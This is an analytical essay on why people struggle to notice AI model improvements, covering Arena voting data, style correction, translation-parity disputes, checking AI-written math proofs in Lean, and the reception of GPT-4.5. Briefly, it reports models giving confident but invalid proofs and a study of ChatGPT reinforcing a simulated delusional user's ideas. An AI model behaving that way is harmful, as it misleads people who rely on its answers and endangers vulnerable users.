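Among the crowd workers, the full correct answer led the one with major errors by only 66 points, an expected score of 59% if a tie counts as half a win. Among the raters with degrees, the lead was 270 points, or 83%. The crowd workers also preferred the longer answer with major errors to a short correct one, but the raters with degrees did not. The degree holders' ratings are based on as few as 28 comparisons for some types of answer.

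A rater can doubt ten cups of coffee a day without a master's degree. Wu and Aji deliberately chose questions that the general public could judge, and their better-educated raters were not specialists in any of the subjects. The crowd's scores therefore reflect how little people check more than what they are able to check. Lack of checking and lack of expertise affect a leaderboard in much the same way, but they need different remedies. More time or better pay might get voters to question the coffee, but neither would help the tenant recognise a repealed statute.

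*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest case of raters judging two models nearly equal when tests showed a gap. At the time, developers were making cheap rivals to ChatGPT by training small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande and colleagues built several of these imitations and asked about 70 crowd workers to compare them with ChatGPT in blind tests on 255 prompts. The workers judged about 70% of the best imitation's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Two equal models would produce that figure if 40% of comparisons were ties.

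On tests with known answers, however, imitation closed little or none of the gap between the small models and ChatGPT in general knowledge, factual questions and programming. Adding more of ChatGPT's answers to the training data left the ratings roughly flat and sometimes lowered the test scores. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explained the difference between two machine-learning methods with an opening summary, a list and a conclusion. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, while the imitation model's was entirely wrong.

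A rater who sees little difference between an imitation and ChatGPT would also see little improvement if a company replaced the imitation with ChatGPT. But the raters judged chat prompts, while the test scores came from other tasks. The imitations may have been nearly as good as ChatGPT on many of the 255 chat prompts and much worse on the test questions. If so, raters saw little difference partly because of a task ceiling, meaning that the prompts left little room for better answers. Gudibande and colleagues had also removed programming prompts because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. Raters could still see some improvements, since they gave higher scores when the imitation started from a larger model.

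In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared how expert and lay readers judged fiction. They had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and writers trained in graduate programmes write passages in the style of 50 award-winning authors. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while lay readers' preferences were mixed. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's passages. The experts therefore noticed a weakness that many lay readers missed, and also noticed when it was fixed. However, there is no agreed correct answer about which prose is better, so one can argue that the lay readers simply had different taste. The same dispute arose over GPT-4.5's writing.

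### Arena's style correction and the Llama 4 episode

Arena's researchers introduced a statistical correction for style in August 2024. Their usual method predicts each vote from the strengths of the two models. The correction adds the differences in length and formatting between the two answers, such as how many headings, lists and bold phrases each contains:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + (weight × difference in style).

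The fit can estimate the weights because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. Length gets a positive weight if voters tend to choose the longer answer even after accounting for which models wrote the answers. Suppose one model usually writes longer answers, and this raises its odds of winning by 25%. It would then appear 39 Elo points above a model with equally good content, and the correction would remove those points.

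Length mattered far more than any formatting feature. With the correction, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. Arena made the corrected ranking its default in 2025, so differences in length are unlikely to explain the close ratings on its more recent leaderboards.

The correction can also remove too much. A longer answer sometimes wins because it contains something useful, and the formula does not separate helpful paragraphs from padding. It also does not adjust for confidence, flattery or warmth, which are harder to count than headings. Most importantly, removing a bias does not give voters any new knowledge. If they cannot recognise the error in a legal answer, their votes on that answer are still close to random after adjusting for length.

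Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how much a model's style might affect its ranking. Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417 on Arena, which put it in second place. The model on the leaderboard was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, different from the one developers could download. It wrote long, excitable answers with many emojis. After complaints, Arena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

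Arena's style correction had moved the experimental model only from second place to fifth, so differences in length and formatting explained only a small part of the gap between the two versions. Style may not account for all of the rest, because the extra tuning may have made some answers more useful. Still, voters ranked two versions with the same name and design 30 places apart. A release that reasons better but writes like its predecessor has no such advantage with voters who cannot follow the reasoning.

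### The precedent in machine translation

Machine translation researchers argued about the limits of raters several years before the same argument arose over chatbots. In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as human translators did. They based this on scores from bilingual crowd workers, who rated one sentence at a time.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison that year with professional translators in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*. The professionals had no clear preference either when judging how accurately single sentences conveyed the original, but they preferred the human translations to the machine ones when they read whole articles. Some errors only show up across sentences, as when a system translates the same name in two ways.

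In their experiment, professionals missed differences in accuracy when they saw too little of the text, so what a judge can detect depends on the conditions of the comparison as well as on the judge's knowledge. A lawyer judging two paragraphs of advice without seeing the lease would have a similar problem.

A larger 2021 study by Markus Freitag and colleagues, *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used only professional translators as judges. They read whole documents translated by the leading systems in the previous year's international translation competition, and marked every error and its severity. Their ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking in the competition, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic scoring programs agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd workers did.

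Translation systems therefore still had room to improve after crowd scores suggested that they matched people. The professionals could see the remaining errors without special tools, which suggests that when everyday users can't see further improvement, someone who knows the subject often can.

### When checking is easier than solving

A natural objection to the judge ceiling is that checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. Similarly, a homeowner who cannot repair a boiler can tell whether the radiators are warm. If most answers were this easy to check, people with no expertise would soon notice when models improved.

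The objection holds where a good answer comes with something that is easy to check. A program can come with tests, and a claim about a document can come with a page number. Users can ask for answers in a form that they can check. For example, checking a quotation against its source takes less expertise than judging a conclusion given without one.

Spot-checking fails when a single error can ruin the result and that error could be anywhere. Suppose one step in a 200-step proof is wrong. A reader who checks 20 steps at random has only a 10% chance of finding it. Checking all 200 takes a long time, and each step may require knowledge that only specialists have.

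For the First Proof challenge of February 2026, eleven mathematicians assembled ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers' own tests of models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two proofs held up under expert review. A layperson would have had no obvious way to pick out those two.

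OpenAI also tried all ten problems with an internal model. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". After consulting experts, OpenAI's chief scientist said that at least six of the solutions had a high chance of being correct, but The Sociable reported that mathematicians had already found possible holes in at least one of those six. Experts were much better able to judge the solutions than lay readers, but even they needed more than a first look.

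AI systems can do some of the checking, though not yet reliably. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that the mathematician Q. Tang wrote with AI assistance. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it, but a specialised checking tool called OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro corrected the argument, and ChatGPT and Codex reviewed it three more times and found no errors. OSVerify then found a second error that again invalidated the proof. A user who relied on those three reviews would have accepted an invalid proof.

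### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematicians faced the same difficulty on a much larger scale that autumn. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in algebra, geometry, computer science and other fields (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). An unreleased OpenAI model produced them, and the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

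Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the manuscripts' main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. For the rest, readers had to rely on OpenAI's own checks or on specialists willing to read the manuscripts.

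Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised fourteen others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Infobae was still reporting three withdrawals in late November. It quoted Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that had no Lean proof.

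Lean removes much of the need for an expert judge, but someone still has to confirm that it checked the right statement. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) explains that Lean can accept a file even when the theorem in it is weaker than the one in the paper being formalized. A file can also compile when its central result depends on "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a missing proof.

Translating a theorem into Lean is difficult even for specialists. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents 50 statements that researchers translated by hand and reviewed before having AI models look for mistakes. The models found errors in 11 of the translations. For another seven papers, they found that the published theorem was false without an additional assumption, usually a trivial one. The researchers confirmed each finding once a model had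 pointed it out, which is also evidence that AI reviewers can sometimes help human judges recognize errors they missed on their own.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced its most famous result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported Hansen's view that the Lean code reflected a different solution from the paper's. OpenAI said that its models might have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians who read only the paper would have studied an argument that no computer had checked.

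The manuscripts were also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, described a colleague's attempt to follow one. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. According to Infobae, he found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

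In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, which people have built up over years. He found features of OpenAI's proofs that may make them harder for people to follow. A proof can be shortened by proving a repeated piece once and then reusing it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the shortening available to them in this way, compared with 73% in mathlib. They also included more intermediate claims that contributed nothing to the proof. These features do not affect whether a proof is valid, and Aryal did not test how well people understood the proofs.

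The best argument for trusting the collection despite this is that few of its results have been withdrawn. The blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, points out that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, and concludes that the model's own checking must be fairly good. This argument gets stronger as more specialists read the manuscripts. But the three withdrawals are only a minimum count of failures, because a proof that nobody has read closely may contain errors nobody has reported.

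Errors can also survive a company's own review. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that a tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that claimed to solve a central problem. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which the paper says people might have needed substantial effort to find. The tool's developers wrote the paper, so they have an interest in showing that it works. They also chose preprints with unusually ambitious claims, so the rate may not apply to OpenAI's other manuscripts. An expert who missed one of these mistakes would have overrated the preprint. But the main conclusions of all eleven survived revision, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, so an expert who found a mistake might have underrated the model.

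The general public heard little about this. thezvi noted that the release did not make front-page news, and suggested that nobody in the news business knew what it meant or thought readers would care. An editor deciding whether to run the story would have needed to know whether the proofs were correct and whether the problems mattered. In October, even number theorists could answer those questions for only part of the collection. Measuring the model's capability still depended on human judges for the results without Lean proofs.

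## When users' standards rise with the technology

A user can see an improvement and still end up no more satisfied. Suppose a job-seeker switches to a model that writes better cover letters than her old one. She is delighted in the first week, but by the third month she expects letters that good and mostly notices that they all open the same way. She would still pick a new letter over an old one if she saw them side by side.

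That last choice distinguishes rising standards from the task and judge ceilings, because under either ceiling her choices would split about evenly. If standards are rising, newer models should keep winning blind comparisons while the share of answers that people find good enough stays flat.

Psychologists described this kind of adjustment long before chatbots. In 1964, Harry Helson set out adaptation-level theory, in which people judge a thing against a reference level formed from their past experience, so the same thing seems worse once they are used to better. In 1971, Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell called the overall result the "hedonic treadmill", in which improvements raise the reference level and contentment drifts back to about where it was.

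People can also count more things as faults when faults become rarer. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that when blue dots became rare, participants began to see purple dots as blue, and when threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening. This happened even when the experimenters warned participants about it and paid them to resist. By analogy, someone who rarely sees a plainly wrong answer may start to count a bland one as bad. But rarity can also have the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that people typically become less willing to report a target when it is rare, and that whether they become more or less willing can depend on whether they learn after each trial if they were right. Arena's voters don't get this feedback and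 learn only which models they compared.

### How rejections can stay flat while answers improve

In the threshold model from the first section, a voter presses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls short of the voter's bar. To put numbers on this, suppose that the quality of the better answer varies from prompt to prompt along a bell curve with average m and a standard deviation of 1. If the bar is at r, then

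share of comparisons rejected = Φ(r − m),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Only the distance between the bar and the average matters:

| Average quality | Bar | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 16% |
| 0 | −0.7 | 24% |
| 0.3 | −0.7 | 16% |
| 0.3 | −1 | 10% |

If a company kept its model unchanged while the bar rose by 0.3, rejections would climb from 16% to 24%, and the company might conclude that something had broken. If the answers then improved by 0.3, rejections would return to 16%, and someone who saw only the first and last figures might conclude that nothing had improved. With a fixed bar, the same improvement would have cut rejections to 10%.

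### Fifteen months of votes on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues, who proposed the threshold model, looked for changes in users' standards in Arena's public record of votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept the 1,260,967 blind votes in which both models had fixed versions. Some of these models were dated releases, such as gpt-4-0314, and others were open models whose developers had published one fixed set of files. They excluded 23 names, such as "gemini-pro", that a company could reassign to a newer model.

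The analysis then compared each of the 2,231 model pairs only with itself. It gave every pair its own baseline rate of "both are bad" votes and estimated how far the pairs moved from their baselines each month. This way, the arrival of better or worse models could not create a trend by changing which pairs people saw.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Chen and colleagues also looked at the fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. In the bell-curve model, raising the bar by about 0.29 standard deviations would produce this increase.

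Voters' preferences between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the stronger model won 66.5% of the decisive votes, with no trend, while rejections rose by about 14 points over seven and a half months. The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023. It fell by as much as 9 points during the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, and recovered only partly.

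Across the whole site, the average rating of the models compared each month rose by 245 Elo points between May 2023 and August 2024, enough for a typical model from the last month to score about 78% against a typical one from the first. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6%.

By August 2024, voters rejected the same pair 17.8 points more often than in May 2023, give or take about 5 points, while the rejection rate across the site rose only 1.2 points. Better models therefore seem to have offset roughly 16 or 17 points of the increase in voters' harshness, although the two figures come from slightly different sets of votes.

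### Whether the voters or something else changed

Voters might have rejected more answers because their prompts got harder, because companies ran the same models differently, or because the website changed. Chen and colleagues re-estimated the trend in 28 ways to test these possibilities. It was positive every time and statistically significant in all but one. These are some of the estimates, followed by three that concern the voters themselves:

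| Votes included | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| The same votes, adjusted for recorded features of the prompt and conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with a single reply | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| All votes, using only the trend between one website change and the next | 1.03 |
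| The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| Each new voter's first vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The table includes answer length because a company can run an unchanged model with new hidden instructions or a tighter output limit, and many such changes would change the length of its answers. Only eight of the 40 models the researchers checked had stable lengths, and rejections of those eight also rose, though more slowly. To check for effects of website changes, the researchers went through the public history of Arena's code and found 56 changes to the voting page. Rejections jumped no more at the eleven largest changes than at comparison dates.

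The prompts are harder to rule out as a cause of the trend. The public record has no text, only features such as language, length and difficulty tags that a language model assigned. Adjusting for these features barely changed the trend. By one standard calculation, the bias from unrecorded features would have to be 36 times as strong as the bias from recorded ones to bring the trend to zero. That calculation assumes that prompt features could explain at most 2.6% of the variation in votes on a given pair. If they could explain 10%, the bias from unrecorded features would have to be only 2.7 times as strong.

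Prompts can also get harder for an old model in a way that difficulty tags don't capture. A model learns nothing new after its training ends, so as time passes it fails more often on questions about last month's news or the latest version of a programming tool. This would make both the same voter over time and newcomers reject both models in a pair more often, and it could leave the models' ranking unchanged, so in these data it would look very much like a rising standard. To explain the whole trend, though, ageing would have to make models fail on a further 1.7% of all prompts every month, or about a fifth of them in a year. That seems too many, so ageing more likely explains part of the rise than all of it.

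### Regular voters and newcomers

Verdicts could also become harsher because the mix of voters changed. If enthusiasts came to Arena first and sceptics later, rejections would rise even if nobody's standards had changed. To check for this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month. These voters became harsher at about the same rate as voters overall, as did the much smaller group who saw the same pair again more than a month later.

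New Arena voters were also harsher from the start. A first vote cast in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than a first vote on the same pair in May 2023. Many of these new voters had presumably already used ChatGPT or its rivals, which could have raised their standards.

A single encounter with a strong model did not make a voter's next verdict harsher. Arena chooses the models, so voters did not control how strong the previous pair was. The result fits Helson's idea of a reference level that pools long experience, rather than a brief contrast with whatever came last.

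The evidence about individuals is less reliable because Arena identifies voters by a scrambled form of their network address. Two colleagues in one office may count as one voter, and a regular who moves to a new connection may count as a newcomer. Some of the harsher "first" votes could therefore have come from experienced users. Arena's visitors also chose to spend time comparing chatbots, so their standards may have risen faster than those of people who use only one.

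Voters can also judge an answer more harshly without raising their standards, if they read it more closely and find more faults. When users complained in July 2023 that GPT-4 had got worse, Peter Welinder of OpenAI denied that the company had made it dumber and suggested that heavier use made people notice problems they had missed before, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI*. Willison (2023) likewise thought it more likely that people were seeing the flaws now that the novelty had worn off.

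Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether people read the answers more closely or raised their standards. Closer reading might have led people to pick the stronger model more often, which didn't happen in 2024, but they could have been finding extra faults in both answers. The distinction matters for the judge ceiling because people who spot more errors have become better judges, which isn't true of people who have only raised their standards.

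The data also cannot show that better AI caused the change. The average quality of the models on Arena rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit the votes equally well.

### Correcting for the change with unchanged models

If the same shift affects every model, researchers can measure it on some models and subtract it from others. Suppose voters rejected a model's comparisons 15% of the time in January and 25% in June, while rejections of unchanged pairs without that model rose by 9 points over the same months. Only one point of the 10-point rise would then be specific to that model.

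Chen and colleagues tested this correction on eighteen unchanged models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Before the correction, rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was significant for seventeen of the models. A company tracking any of those seventeen would have had reason to think its model was getting worse. After the correction, the average trend was 0.19 points a month, and the rise was still significant for only three models.

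This is strong evidence that the shift was common to all the models, but weaker evidence that it was in the voters, because the subtraction removes anything the models share, including harder prompts and ageing knowledge. Fixed answers would be a stricter baseline than fixed models, since an unchanged model still receives new prompts. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes this kind of baseline for software that uses one AI model to grade another. The grader regularly re-marks a set of saved items that people have already scored. The items and human scores never change, so if the grader's marks on them change, the grader must have changed.

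Subtracting the shift in users' standards is not always right. If people now need more from a chatbot than they did in 2023, a company that wants to know whether its customers are satisfied should judge its chatbot by their current standards. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the figures with and without the subtraction.

### Satisfaction after August 2024

The votes in the study end just before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Later figures from a talk by Arena's Peter Gostev, AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), suggest that models have since improved faster than voters' standards have risen. In comparisons between the 25 strongest models, voters rejected both answers about 17–20% of the time before reasoning models arrived, about 12% after o1, and about 9% in the latest period. In the bell-curve model, the average answer moved 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations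 further above voters' standard.

The rejection rate fell for difficult work too. On software prompts from people with professional expertise, it dropped from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Creative writing improved less than mathematics, and medicine, finance and law improved less than the quantitative fields.

These figures can't show whether standards stopped rising or answers improved faster than standards. The set of models changed over time, and Gostev warns that users' prompts and expectations did too. The website also changed. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* dates the official launch of a new interface to 27 May 2025.

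A simple model of adaptation shows how satisfaction could be flat in one period and rise in another. Suppose users' bar moves a fraction a of the way to current quality each month, while quality improves by g. The gap between them then settles at g/a. If quality rises by 0.1 standard deviations a month and the bar moves a tenth of the way, answers stay one standard deviation above the bar on average, and voters reject 16% of comparisons for as long as quality keeps improving at that rate.

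If progress slows to half that speed, rejections rise to about 26% after a year and eventually to 31%, even though every model is better than the one before. If progress doubles in speed, rejections fall to about 2%. These rates are invented, and the real ones can't be determined from the Arena data. But if people adapt roughly like this, their satisfaction depends on how fast the models are improving rather than how good they are. Steady progress would feel flat, and disappointed users may be mistaking a real slowdown for a stop.

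### When ChatGPT did change

Standards can't explain every complaint, because companies also alter models without changing their names. The best-known evidence appeared in July 2023, the same month as Welinder's denial. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a study by a different Chen, gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same tasks. Some of GPT-4's results, from the revised version of the study, were:

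| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that ran exactly as the model supplied it | 52% | 10% |
| The same code without stray formatting | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions that combine several sources | 1.2% | 37.8% |

GPT-4 had therefore changed a great deal in three months, but not simply for the worse. The June version wrote correct programs more often, but wrapped them in formatting marks that stopped them from running. The score on questions with several sources also rose partly because of format, since the software around the model could not read some of the March version's correct answers. On the medical questions, the score fell by only about 4 points, but 12% of the individual answers changed. A doctor who relied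 on one of those answers might have noticed a change that barely shows in the average.

The result for prime numbers shows how easily a change in a model's behavior can be mistaken for a loss of ability. The study's first version tested only primes, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task and that the study gave no evidence of lost capability.

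Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added composite numbers of their own, and the March version still did much better than the June one. The choice of numbers may explain the disagreement. The revised study drew its composites at random from a range where more than half of them are even, and so can be recognized by their last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30. The March version may have ruled out the easy composites and guessed at the rest. If so, GPT-4 did get worse at the task, but by much less than it first appeared. The June version also mostly stopped writing out its reasoning when asked to, and the average answer on this task fell from 638 characters to 4.

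Narayanan and Kapoor took the complaints seriously, pointing out that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability, because people build routines around the prompts that work for them. Someone whose program stopped running in June gained little from better code inside the formatting. Willison doubted that GPT-4 had got weaker but still criticised OpenAI for changing it without documenting the changes.

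Models have continued to change under fixed names. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas over 20-turn conversations. They tested GPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name in OpenAI's API. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

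Kirgis and colleagues also found that the older GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as on the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI offered the developer version for evaluating how the website version behaves. A researcher who tests a model only through the developer interface could therefore miss a change that ChatGPT users have correctly noticed.

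## The reception of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 against the measurements

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August, and many people took each launch as a sign that AI was levelling off. We can compare their complaints with test scores and blind votes.

### What OpenAI's testers preferred

OpenAI built GPT-4.5 using the older method of training a bigger model on more text. The model had no reasoning mode, although OpenAI's reasoning models were already ahead in mathematics and programming. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On GPT-4.5* quotes Altman's launch-day warning that the model "won't crush benchmarks" and his remark that it was the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person.

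OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) reported how often human testers preferred the new model's answers to GPT-4o's. The Elo leads follow from the formula in the first section:

| Type of request | GPT-4.5's win rate over GPT-4o | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 63.2% | 94 |
| Everyday | 57.0% | 49 |
| Creative | 56.8% | 48 |

DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5* gives the same figures for the same types of request as OpenAI's announcement. Helicone's *GPT 4.5 Released* gives different figures of 70.8%, 56.9% and 58.4%. OpenAI did not state the number of testers or a margin of error.

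GPT-4.5's lead was largest on professional requests. This fits the task-ceiling explanation, since those requests probably leave more room for a better answer. If testers chose GPT-4.5 whenever they saw a difference and otherwise guessed, they saw one on 26% of professional requests and 14% of everyday ones. Zvi wanted to see the results with an "about the same" button, or without the questions that GPT-4o already answered about as well as possible. Either would have tested the explanation more directly. The creative requests fit it less well. GPT-4.5's lead was smallest there, although OpenAI had advertised the model's creativity and a poem or a joke can usually be improved.

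Users can easily miss leads of this size. One person would need about 400 blind comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a 57% preference at the usual 95% confidence level. People remember GPT-4 as a leap, but it beat GPT-3.5 only 70% to 30%, as the podcaster Nathan Labenz, whom Zvi quotes, pointed out. That is a lead of about 147 Elo points. GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o on professional requests was nearly two-thirds as large, although the testers and requests were different.

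### Facts that few users look up

GPT-4.5 improved most clearly at recalling obscure facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions, it answered 62.5% correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o and 47% for o1. OpenAI also reported a hallucination rate of 37.1%, down from 61.8% for GPT-4o.

GPT-4.5 hallucinated less than GPT-4o almost entirely because it answered more questions correctly. Correct and hallucinated answers add up to 100% for GPT-4o and 99.6% for GPT-4.5, so both models answered nearly every question. The two figures for o1 add up to only 91%, so it seems to have declined about one question in eleven.

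The system card, a safety document that OpenAI (2025) published on the same day, reports a larger gain on questions about people. GPT-4.5 answered 78% correctly, compared with 28% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5's hallucination rate was 19%, down from 52% for GPT-4o, though o1 had already reached 20%.

If one in twenty of a user's requests depended on a fact as obscure as those in SimpleQA, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 would correct about one answer in every 80 requests. The user would notice only by already knowing the fact or looking it up, because the wrong name for a minor painter's teacher looks as plausible as the right one. The SimpleQA gain best fits the idea of an improvement that users could not see, of all those OpenAI measured in GPT-4.5, because most requests did not need the extra knowledge and users usually could not check the answers to those that did.

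### GPT-4.5 against the models already available

In mathematics and programming, GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o but mostly worse than o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had already released:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
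| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

Someone who wanted help with a proof or a software bug had good reason to be unimpressed by GPT-4.5. Its system card described it as "not a frontier model", a phrase that OpenAI later removed, according to Zvi. METR tested an early version and placed it between GPT-4o and o1.

GPT-4.5's price made the comparison with GPT-4o worse. Willison noted in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025) that developers paid $75 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads), 30 times the price of GPT-4o. He also waited 112 seconds for GPT-4.5 to draw a pelican on a bicycle. At first OpenAI offered the model only to developers and to people on its $200-a-month plan, so most users could judge it only from other people's examples.

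Reviewers mostly compared GPT-4.5 with what they already had. Schwartz, in *ChatGPT 4.5 understands subtext, but it doesn't feel like an enormous leap*, wrote in TechRadar that people on the free plan were not missing much. Every's *GPT-4.5 Won't Blow Your Mind. It Might Befriend It Instead* called it "not a major step up" from GPT-4o but a step in a new direction. Fortune (2025) said the launch highlighted OpenAI's struggle to stay in front. That judgement concerns one company and could be true even if AI as a whole was improving quickly.

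A reviewer can also measure a large gain and still be disappointed. The video *GPT 4.5 - not so much wow* tested the model on the reviewer's own benchmark of trick questions about everyday situations. In an early run, GPT-4.5 scored about 35%, roughly twice GPT-4o's 18%, but Anthropic's much cheaper Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 45%. The video also tested the emotional intelligence that OpenAI had advertised. In one prompt, a newlywed described his wife drawing blood from his toes with scissors while he slept, and asked how to understand American humour better. GPT-4.5 began by congratulating him on his honeymoon and mentioned the scissors only later, while Claude mentioned them immediately. Viewers needed no expertise to see that difference, so neither a task ceiling nor a judge ceiling explains the reviewer's disappointment.

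Some specialists thought the public was being unfair to GPT-4.5. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI observed that ten times more training compute had usually added about 10 points on GPQA. GPT-4.5 had scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4o, he said, and people still weren't impressed. Other specialists shared the disappointment. The forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo said they now expected advanced AI somewhat later, Lifland because GPT-4.5 seemed little better than GPT-4o at 15 times the price. Bob McGrew, until recently OpenAI's chief research officer, concluded that in 2025 reasoning was a better use of computing power than larger models. These specialists knew the benchmarks well, and they saw shrinking gains from one method, making models larger, as the reports of December 2024 had already described.

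### Karpathy's five prompts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had tried GPT-4.5 for a few days before its release. He wrote that "everything is a little bit better", but not in ways that were easy to point to. To let others judge, he posted unlabelled pairs of answers to five light-hearted prompts, including a request for a poem, and asked people to vote. One answer in each pair came from GPT-4.5 and the other from GPT-4. (Willison names the older model as GPT-4o, but other accounts say GPT-4.)

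Karpathy preferred GPT-4.5's answers on all five prompts, but voters preferred GPT-4's on four of them. GPT-4.5 received 56%, 43% and 35% of the votes on the first three prompts, according to Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* (2025).

Five prompts are too few to show much about which model was better at writing. If GPT-4.5 wrote the more popular answer to 57% of all such prompts, it would still lose at least four out of five about 11% of the time. Two equal models would produce that result 19% of the time. More voters would not have helped much, because even a thousand votes on one poem are mostly evidence about that poem. The poll is better evidence that Karpathy's preference was unusual, since he had liked all five of GPT-4.5's answers.

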